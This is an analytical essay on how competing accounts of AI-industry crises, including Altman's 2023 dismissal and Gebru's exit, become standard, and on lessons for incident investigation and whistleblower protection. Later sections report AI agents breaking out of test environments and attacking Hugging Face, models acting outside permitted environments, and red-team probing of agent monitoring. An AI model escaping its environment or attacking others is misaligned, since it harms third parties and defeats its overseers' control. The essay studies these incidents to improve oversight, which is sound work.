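A good objection to these explanations is that someone who deceived his colleagues can call it a difference of perspective and use research on memory as a respectable excuse. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" when he testified about his dismissal, but a person would say that whether or not he had been honest.

When an insider's account is contradicted, readers should not assume either an honest error or a lie without further evidence. John Dean's testimony contradicted a tape recording, yet Neisser thought Dean was mostly trying to tell the truth. Neisser also wrote that Dean had "perhaps deliberately" misrepresented his optimism in September 1972, so the same testimony may contain both honest errors and deliberate misrepresentation.

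Several things that people often take for signs of lying are poor ones. Honest witnesses get dates and wording wrong, and they remember themselves as wiser and more important than they were. Vivid detail and confidence are equally poor signs of honesty. Better evidence of a false statement includes the following:

- **The speaker had written or signed something that contradicts it.** Kwon told OpenAI's staff that the team had caught the equity threat about a month earlier, yet his name was on a letter making that threat. This is more serious if he wrote the letter than if someone added his name to a standard form.
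- **The speaker had no time to forget.** Jeff Dean announced that Gebru had resigned the morning after Kacholia ended her employment. If he had read Kacholia's email, poor memory can't explain why he left out that Google had chosen the date. He may still have thought "resign" was a fair description.
- **A private record shows that the speaker knew better.** In his journal, Brockman worried that committing to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie. Had he given Musk that promise the same week, the journal would come close to proving deception.
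- **The speaker repeats the claim after seeing evidence against it.** Sutskever did the opposite over GPT-4 Turbo, admitting that he hadn't really known.
- **The truth would have been much less useful to the speaker.** Neisser doubted that John Dean had invented his account of Nixon's opening remarks, because the real conversation was just as damaging to Nixon.

The accusation about McCauley looks bad for Altman on the last of these tests. If he wanted Toner off the board, telling Sutskever that McCauley agreed would have helped him, and telling the truth would not. But this matters only if he said it, and Hagey's report of the conversation does not settle whether he did. If there were a message from Altman to Sutskever giving McCauley's supposed view, and one from McCauley to Altman that week saying the opposite, a misunderstanding would be very unlikely.

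## How one account becomes the standard one

OpenAI's directors were the first to explain why they had dismissed Altman, but this helped them little. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement on 17 November 2023, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he couldn't give details, according to 中国企业家杂志's summary of Karen Hao's book. The board tried again that Sunday, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Field reports that Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one.

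Altman's supporters were posting hearts and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which anyone could repeat without knowing why the board had acted. The directors weren't giving the examples that their account needed.

Gebru started from a much weaker position in December 2020, but her description of her departure became the standard one. She had an email from Kacholia, a Google vice president, and was willing to talk about it, so reporters could compare Google's word "resign" with what Kacholia had written.

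Who is free to speak also changes over time. OpenAI's exit agreements kept many former employees quiet until May 2024. By 2026 people had become much more willing to discuss Altman's honesty, according to Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. A reader who followed the coverage might conclude that Altman had become less honest, even though part of the change was that more people were willing to talk.

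Journalists can confirm actions more easily than motives. In March 2024, the New York Times reporter who posts as mikeisaac (2024) announced that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before the firing. Several people could confirm a fact like that. It was much harder to report whether she wanted him dismissed, and she and Sutskever still gave different answers under oath two years later.

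Finally, an account can become standard only if it can be shortened, and shortening can leave out important facts. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) is an accurate headline, but it omits the reason for the verdict, which was that Musk had sued too late. Someone who reads only the headline could easily think the jury had rejected his claim about the charity.

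### Framing contests

Political scientists have studied similar arguments after public emergencies. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) use the term "framing contest" for the struggle between officials and their critics to say what happened, who was responsible and what should change. Each side tries to escape blame, keep or gain political strength and advance the policies it already supports. Boin and his colleagues draw on 15 such contests to look for factors that explain what happens to the people and institutions in charge, and to their policies. They call these factors only "potentially crucial" and present the work as the foundations of a theory.

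Their distinction between the two results is useful for AI companies because the side that wins on the first may still make concessions on the second. Altman got his job back, but the new board tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. Google never rehired Gebru, but it changed its research review.

The comparison has limits. After a flood or bombing, the public can at least see that something terrible happened, whereas most events in these AI cases took place in private meetings and messages. A government may also face a parliament or public inquiry it does not control, but OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm that examined Altman's dismissal.

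Later work has paid more attention to timing. Leiden Security and Global Affairs describes a study of mayors after three Dutch riot crises, including the riots at Hoek van Holland in 2009 and in Haren in 2012. The study allows for people changing their strategy during the aftermath. OpenAI's official explanation for firing Altman changed. The old board accused him of a lack of candour, and four months later its new chair blamed a breakdown in trust. The lawyers carried out their review between the two statements, but the people speaking for OpenAI also changed in that time.

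### The long accounts of OpenAI

Most people who now write about the company rely on three long works of journalism, whose authors had quite different access.

Altman cooperated with Keach Hagey's biography of him, *The Optimist* (2025). In May 2025 he wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the books then coming out about them, hers and one by Ashlee Vance. Hagey portrays him as a gifted fundraiser whose habit of telling people what they want to hear keeps turning colleagues against him. She attributes his dismissal mainly to how he managed people.

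Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025) without such help from Altman, but she interviewed about 260 people, many of them from inside the company. She had been reporting on the company since visiting it in 2019. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's data, labour and natural resources in the name of progress. She treats the firing as one episode in a larger argument about power.

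Altman's cooperation gave Hagey his answers and probably made it easier for people close to him to talk to her, but it also gave him a chance to influence what she heard. Hao didn't have that problem, though she had less chance to test her sources' stories against his. The two books' accounts of the firing are not fully independent, because so few people saw the important events.

The accounts can still differ in useful ways. Hagey and Hao both report that Altman told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to leave the board. In Hao's version, Sutskever checked with that director, who denied it. She said she had not even read Toner's paper and had only suggested that Altman speak to Toner directly. Shorter retellings leave out that last detail, which makes an honest mistake a little easier to imagine because it suggests that she and Altman had at least discussed the subject.

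The third work is the New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they spoke to more than a hundred people closely connected to Altman, and to Altman himself many times over 18 months. They also had Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes, so their article probably has the strongest documentary evidence of the three. According to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, the article's central premise is that advanced AI requires leaders of extraordinary integrity.

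An investigation into whether one man can be trusted will naturally collect stories in which people say he deceived them. People rarely tell stories about meetings at which he told the truth, so 16,000 words of examples can't show how often he misled people. The introduction to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a legal podcast episode about the article, praises its "cohesive narrative with receipts". The cohesion makes the article easier to repeat but adds no evidence beyond the receipts.

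The timing also helped, because the article came out in the month the Musk trial began. When Murati's testimony was played in May, Harrison Dupré referred readers to the article as background on Altman's reputation. Much of the same material had already circulated. Nolan (2025) reported on "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts that two watchdog groups had gathered to argue for reform. Such collections are convenient, but they don't add new witnesses.

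Each audience also takes something different from the same reporting. Klonick and her guests talked about possible fraud, safety and national security. 中国企业家杂志 retold Hao's book two days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and used it to ask how far a company should depend on its chief executive. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from the firing, but it has little to do with Hao's comparison of AI companies to empires.

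### A nickname and a film

OpenAI insiders call the five days in November 2023 "the Blip", and Farrow and Marantz use the name too. It may have begun as a joke, since the Marvel films use the same name for the disappearance and return of half the universe's population. A blip is usually a short, unimportant interruption, so the name suits people who would like to treat the firing as a mistake that OpenAI quickly corrected. The name fits poorly, though, because people were still disputing the event's causes in court two and a half years later.

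Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*, with Andrew Garfield as Altman, will probably reach more people than any of the written accounts. The New York Film Festival showed it in October (ScreenAnarchy, *New York 2026 Review*, 2026), and it opens in cinemas on Christmas Day (Bonk, *The first trailer for the Sam Altman biopic is damn creepy*, 2026). Its distributor, Neon, released another trailer on 30 November to mark ChatGPT's birthday (Welch, *Neon Wishes ChatGPT a Happy Birthday Ahead of 'Artificial' Release*, 2026).

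The film is not meant to be neutral. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins* (2026) compares its Altman to a manipulative Bond villain. Strange's *Sam Altman Can't Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for 'Artificial'* (2026) describes a scene from the trailer in which his team begs him to take safety more seriously while he plays Candy Crush on his phone. The scene quickly shows a chief executive who doesn't listen, but it could also persuade audiences that OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety, an explanation that Emmett Shear and the WilmerHale review had both rejected.

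### What happened to "creating chaos"

The history of one phrase shows how an account can change without anyone intending it. Murati complained about chaos in her 2022 list of grievances and again in the video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026.

| Report | What Murati is supposed to have said |
|---|---|
| Business Insider, quoted by Slashdot | Her problem with Altman was not safety: "it is about Sam creating chaos" |
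| Reuters, 6 May | Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceptive |
| Reuters, printed in Khaleej Times on 7 May | The same, without the remark about safety |
| Bloomberg, 12 May | Musk was "creating chaos" among top executives |

Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives the fullest wording. It includes "Sam" inside the quotation, and the Reuters report by Bensinger and Babu (2026) also applies the phrase to Altman. So Bloomberg Government's version is almost certainly wrong.

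Somebody condensing a week of testimony could easily have attached the phrase to the wrong man. A few days before the 12 May story, Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) had covered witnesses' criticisms of both men. The 12 May story links to that article and discusses both men's management in the paragraph before the error. Bloomberg later updated the story with more of Altman's testimony, but the updated text still names Musk and carries no correction.

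A smaller difference concerns another of Murati's sentences. In Business Insider's version, Altman would say one thing to one person and "a completely different thing" to another, while Reuters has "completely the opposite". Both present the words as a direct quotation from the same video. The difference matters a little, because telling two people opposite things sounds more like lying than telling them different things, which a manager can do out of tact or carelessness. The court's transcript should show which version is right.

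The wrong name probably did less damage than the missing remark about safety. Anyone who knows that Musk left in 2018 will suspect an error. But the quotation Khaleej Times printed was accurate, and a reader could fit it into almost any explanation of the firing, including the safety explanation that Murati was rejecting. Harrison Dupré's article on the same deposition was also accurate, but it began with Altman's alleged false statement about a safety review, which would give readers a very different idea of what had bothered her.

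### "Lying to us all the time"

Sutskever's memo included a third-hand claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out. Farrow and Marantz found much better evidence for it. They spoke to several of the firm's founders and partners and saw material from the time. They also reported that Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, had told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

Graham answered on X, in posts that Daring Fireball reproduces. He remembered making a narrower remark, after Altman had resigned. When a partner told him that some partners had been unhappy under Altman, Graham replied that Altman had said they were all happy, "so he was either out of touch or lying to us". He added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake.

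If Graham is right, an either-or comment on one subject had become an unqualified accusation about everything. But he was also relying on memory, and the colleagues may have been describing a different conversation. Graham says that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, never removed Altman and only asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. He also says they had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". Colleagues could easily have described that pressure by saying Altman was "removed".

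In May 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman was becoming its chairman, then edited the post to say he had stepped away from any formal position, and later deleted that statement too. These public statements show that the plan changed, but they don't settle who wanted the change.

### Where each case stands

| Episode | Standard account | Main rival | Effect of later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
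| Musk's exit, 2018 | None | Musk says the others stole a charity; OpenAI says he wanted control | Emails and Brockman's journal hurt both sides |
| Gebru's exit, 2020 | Google fired her over a critical paper | Google said she resigned | Little change |
| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, 2020–21 | They left over safety | Altman's defenders blame Amodei's ambition | Reporting in 2026 added a feud over authority |
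| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The directors no longer trusted what he told them | Altman blames misunderstandings; others still say safety | Large change |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI threatened former employees' equity | None, except on what Altman knew | Leaked documents established the threat |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack | None that is serious | The number rose from one or two within weeks |
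| OpenAI's firing of three researchers, 2026 | None yet | OpenAI says they mishandled information; they say it punished safety work | Too little evidence so far |
| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 2026 | A whistleblower exposed the company | He dissented from a known policy | His own interview weakens the label |

Evidence changed these accounts most when it supplied a plain fact, such as a clause in a contract or a count of agents, and much less when people were arguing about intentions. During the Musk trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted the lack of a decisive document and quoted the judge as saying the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The trial produced much new material about 2018, but both sides could still interpret it as supporting their own account.

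Altman's dismissal is the best example of an account that changed. In late 2023, safety was the easiest explanation to believe. After the May 2026 testimony, Field described the cause as an alleged pattern of lying or omission. But Fried and Reiter's 2026 article still gives the safety explanation, and *Artificial* may revive it.

Accounts of Gebru's case have hardly changed, partly because Google never published its inquiry. People worried about discrimination by AI have retold her story much more than people worried about catastrophe, who are more likely to tell the story of Anthropic's founders. In both stories, people with principles leave a company that won't listen to them, and retellings tend to leave out the quarrels over who had authority.

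Either account of the October 2026 firings could still become the standard one. "OpenAI fires whistleblowers" is short and close to what Greg Casar said when the news broke. OpenAI's version is almost as short, and the company holds most of the documents. If it releases none of them, people will probably believe whichever account fits what they already thought of OpenAI.

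## What has been learned, and whether the lessons depend on the account

People began drawing lessons from these crises long before they agreed on what had happened. Some lessons depend on which account is true. OpenAI needed a different chief executive if Altman deceived the board, but different directors if the board misjudged him. A robust lesson is sound under every credible account, so a company can act on it without waiting for the dispute to end.

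### Learning from events that happen once

OpenAI's board has dismissed a chief executive only once. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events this rare. People in an organisation need to agree on what happened so that they can keep working together, but they also need to be right about it, and these needs can conflict. In March 2024 OpenAI's new board seems to have done more to help people agree on what happened than to help them get it right. Most people at the company could probably accept "a breakdown in trust" as an explanation, whoever they thought was at fault.

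Studying near misses is one way to learn more from rare events, but near misses are ambiguous. A narrowly avoided collision shows both that the danger was real and that pilots can avoid it. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is ambiguous in the same way. By Murati's account, the model got its safety review after she checked what Altman had told her. OpenAI could treat this as proof that its safeguard worked, or as a warning that the safeguard depended on one executive deciding to check. The warning is more useful, and it holds even if Altman made an honest mistake.

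Investigators also bring assumptions. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight treated accidents as the result of sometimes complicated chains of causes. The causes that investigators found reflected the manuals' assumptions, and investigators then typically treated each cause as a specific problem to fix. This matters for the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI's terms did not let the outside investigators examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so their report can't show that training was not to blame.

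Even a disaster may not change people's minds because, as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out, people can explain an accident afterwards as fitting what they already believed. After the events of November 2023, people who distrusted Altman and people who distrusted nonprofit boards both became more confident in their views.

The best figures on learning from failure come from airlines. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers the 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents that 310 US commercial airlines had between 1983 and 1997. It sorts the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measures their variety with the formula −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. The score is 0 if all the causes fall in one category and 1.39 if they are split equally among four.

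Airlines whose accidents and incidents over the previous three years had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. The average was about four per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. These estimates control for the number and severity of past events and for each airline's size, age and profits.

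Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes stop an airline from simply blaming the pilot. One executive told them about two accidents in the same year, one after a pilot decided not to de-ice a plane and the other after a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. The mistakes seemed unrelated until the airline realised that everyone involved had been hurrying to get planes away on time, a pressure that firing the pilot would not have removed.

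The study doesn't prove this explanation, because the pilots themselves may have learned more from varied accidents. The largest airlines gained nothing from variety in their own accidents and seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience instead.

Some of OpenAI's crises may also share a cause: by the following accounts, important information did not reach the people who were supposed to act on it. Altman says he did not know that the company was threatening former employees' equity. The old directors learned from a chain of emails that he owned the Startup Fund. In July 2026, managers dealing with a security problem did not know what another team had seen in May. If Altman did know about the equity threat, only the other two examples support this explanation.

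### What people learned from Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape from a booster rocket. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched at about 36°F (2°C).

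The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster called the decision process "seriously flawed". It found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that NASA's top officials had not heard about the engineers' objections. It also traced the problem with the seals back over several years. But most people remembered a story about managers who broke the safety rules under pressure to keep to a schedule. The natural remedy was to replace the managers and enforce the rules.

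The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same view, but in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded from NASA's records that the managers had mostly followed the rules. For example, they repeatedly waived a launch restriction, but NASA's procedures allowed them to. Engineers had first seen damage to the seals in 1981. They and their managers analysed each new case, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

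If Vaughan is right, new managers working under the same rules would probably have made the same mistake. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) mentions Challenger as a case in which people did not deal effectively with warning signals. That is true under either account, but Vaughan explained why the signals had stopped looking like warnings. Her explanation suggests that people who have not grown used to the risk should judge it.

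NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to accept it. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work and found that NASA's safety staff still depended on money from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

The 1986 commission had already recommended an independent safety office, and Vaughan's account also supports one, so that lesson doesn't depend on which account is right. Replacing the managers made sense mainly if they were the problem. Some insiders never stopped blaming them, including Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against the launch.

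OpenAI faces a similar question about the message board that one of its teams noticed in May 2026. If someone knew it was serious and failed to report it, the company needs clearer rules and perhaps disciplinary action. But if its staff had seen so many small escapes that another one seemed ordinary, it needs outsiders to look at what its agents are doing. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) repeats an unnamed employee's remark to Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. This sounds like Vaughan's pattern, but it is only one anonymous remark.

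### Three accounts of November 2023

The evidence now supports three credible accounts of Altman's dismissal. All may be partly true, but each implies a different reform. If Altman deceived his directors, the obvious remedy was to replace him. If the directors were too inexperienced, which is close to what Sutskever said of them, OpenAI needed directors who had overseen large companies. The directors may also have been right but powerless, because employees wanted their share sale to go ahead and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. In that case, OpenAI needed a structure in which people with a financial stake could not reverse the board's decision.

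| Reform | If Altman deceived the board | If the board was inexperienced | If money could override the board | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | Fixes the main problem | May punish someone who did little wrong | Leaves the next board just as weak | No |
| Appoint more experienced directors | Helps if he does not choose them | Fixes the main problem | They could lose the same fight | No |
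| Stop employees and investors from reversing a dismissal | Protects a good decision | Protects a bad decision | Fixes the main problem | No |
| Question firsthand witnesses before acting | Makes the case harder to deny | Prevents decisions based on hearsay | Gives directors evidence to show employees | Yes |
| Put reasons and findings in writing | Makes it harder to change the story later | Makes directors test their reasoning | Lets directors answer critics quickly | Yes |
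| Send safety approvals straight to the board | Removes a chance to misreport them | Gives directors facts they might not ask for | Gives directors a record they can show others | Yes |

The lessons that hold whichever account is true are modest, and following them might not have saved the board, since Murati knew why the directors had fired Altman and still opposed them. But better evidence would have helped the directors decide whether to fire him, and a written record would have helped everyone who had to judge the decision afterwards.

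Giving the chief executive a chance to reply is harder to classify. It is plainly right if the board was inexperienced, but a deceptive chief executive could use the warning to block his dismissal, as Sutskever feared. A board could suspend him for two weeks while somebody checks the evidence, but at OpenAI a suspension might have set off the same revolt.

Written findings carry legal risk, which may be why WilmerHale produced none. But they don't have to be public, and later directors can check them.

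Written reasons would also have helped in the disputes over dismissals. Google would not send Gebru its objections to her paper, and Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. A dated record of why someone was fired helps an employer that had a good reason, and makes it harder for one that didn't to come up with a better reason later.

### What changed, and what prompted it

Outside pressure or embarrassment came before most of the changes. In June 2024, less than three weeks after Kelsey Piper's first article on OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

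- not to use contracts to stop people from criticising them over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let employees criticise them openly
- not to punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

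California adopted part of this in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a bill that also protected whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

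Aschenbrenner sent his memo on security to OpenAI's board before SB 53 existed. A similar memo might have legal protection today if it described a catastrophic danger. An employee first has to show that the report contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. That rule suits cases where a real breach and a wish to punish may both have contributed to the firing. But it wouldn't necessarily help someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, not to manage their risks.

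The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its employment agreements in 2024, introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and it would protect reports about a failure to respond to a substantial danger even if nobody had broken a law. Workers could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, and they could not sign these rights away.

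AI companies mostly opened up to outside assessors after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic promised to let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, according to Nolan, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors in November. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents and found several new ones. This partly filled a gap in the August investigation, whose terms had excluded OpenAI's safeguards. Not all of this openness was a response to the break-in, since METR had done a similar test at Anthropic in March 2026.

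One company can also learn from another's disclosure. In a letter to Dario Amodei, Casar (2026) writes that Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The company might not have done so if OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months.

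The same letter shows how little a company may disclose when disclosure is voluntary. Casar had asked Anthropic for its logs and for the number of times its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. He says the company did not release the logs, give the number or fully answer most of his other questions. He is a critic of the company, but he lists the questions, so anyone can compare them with Anthropic's reply.

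OpenAI now says it wants binding rules. In September it asked Congress to require independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported a bill on outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It took both steps within weeks of its August report on the break-in.

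### Telling a private evaluator

American law probably does not protect an employee who gives confidential information to METR or a similar organisation without permission. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, who says that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. SB 53 follows the same pattern, as would the federal bill. A federal law on trade secrets gives immunity to people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer, but METR is neither.

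Korbak's defence is that talking to METR was his job. An employee doesn't need whistleblower protection to send an evaluator what his company has authorised, so Korbak's case depends on what OpenAI had authorised. Balesni's case may be harder, because his contacts included people at other companies.

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups. There is a good argument for that view, since any group can call itself a safety organisation, and a competitor could fund one. But "Right to Warn" includes an independent organisation among the recipients with reason, since a state attorney general's office may have nobody who can read an agent's records and tell whether they are alarming.

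A government could approve particular private bodies to receive disclosures. Britain already lets workers report concerns about child welfare to the NSPCC, a charity on an official list. In July 2026 members of the US House proposed that the Commerce Department accredit auditors for AI security, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Congress could give those auditors the right to receive disclosures and a duty to keep them confidential.

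### Who should investigate

A week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR described what a full investigation should involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents and let independent researchers lead or closely review inquiries into the worst ones. Investigators would ask what the agents did, what motivated them, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would need to interview staff, search the training data and run the models themselves in similar situations. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

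The six-day investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong pointed out that the investigators could not even question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI had a sensible reason to do this, since the model had just attacked another company. But locking it away also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would attack again.

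METR's plan still depends on companies agreeing to it. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two of Bullock's colleagues, want a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and hire experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their model, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records for it.

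The NTSB has two other features worth copying. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator. It also looks for the probable cause of an accident without deciding who is legally liable, and people suing for damages can't use its conclusions as evidence. Witnesses therefore have less reason to be defensive than they would in a lawsuit like *Musk v. Altman*.

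Unlike a plane crash, an AI incident can go unnoticed by the company or be kept secret. Haunschild and Sullivan make a similar distinction within aviation. Airlines reported accidents accurately because accidents are difficult to conceal, but they reported lesser incidents less consistently. The number of reported incidents rose substantially after the FAA introduced computerised surveillance in 1984. An agency with the NTSB's powers could do little about an AI incident it never heard about.

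Current reporting laws don't solve this problem. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Under that law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report near misses and incidents during training and internal use, preserve specified data, and accept independent investigations of serious cases. It also suggests trying a safe harbour that would reduce penalties for companies that report early and candidly.

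Aviation has a well-tested version of that idea. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator, the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

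Those exclusions address the most obvious objection to a safe harbour, that companies would use it to escape the consequences of serious harm. They rule out protection for an attack on another company, but a near miss could still qualify. Confidential reporting and accident investigation also serve different purposes, because an AI engineer who notices something odd needs somewhere to report it before there is an accident to investigate.

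Congress has shown interest but has acted slowly. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of the break-in and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senators can demand evidence, but they have few technical staff and often have reasons to seek publicity. A permanent body would be better suited to the work. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on one such proposal in November. The body's independence would need legal protection, since the Trump administration dismissed the members of an earlier body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in January 2025.

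### Secrets, privacy and disputes about people

AI companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. The training data and staff interviews that METR wants could reveal how a company builds its best models, and details of an escape could help attackers. Outside investigators can also suffer break-ins. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, though METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

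This is a good reason to control who sees the evidence, but not to refuse to investigate. Arnold and Llerena suggest clear triggers for opening an inquiry, limits that keep it to the incident, and legal protection for confidential material. Investigators could also examine the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did. The important difference is that OpenAI decided what to leave out of the published report, whereas a government body could hear the company's objections and then decide for itself.

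Privacy is more difficult. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so their records probably contained little about customers, but records of an incident involving a customer's agent could expose medical questions or business plans. Removing employees' names may not hide their identities, because a report about "the technical contact for METR" would identify Korbak to everyone at OpenAI. Interviewees may need a promise that managers will not see what they said, and some details may have to stay out of the published report permanently.

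An accident investigator could find out how an agent reached the internet, but could not settle most of the personnel disputes, such as whether Gebru was too difficult to work with or whether OpenAI should have trusted Balesni. The investigator could still establish who sent which message, what the written policy was at the time, and what happened to colleagues who did the same thing. A court or employment tribunal could then decide whether a dismissal was lawful.

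It would be a mistake for the same people to investigate the next break-in and decide who deserves to be fired for it. The employees who knew most about it would then have good reason to say as little as possible.
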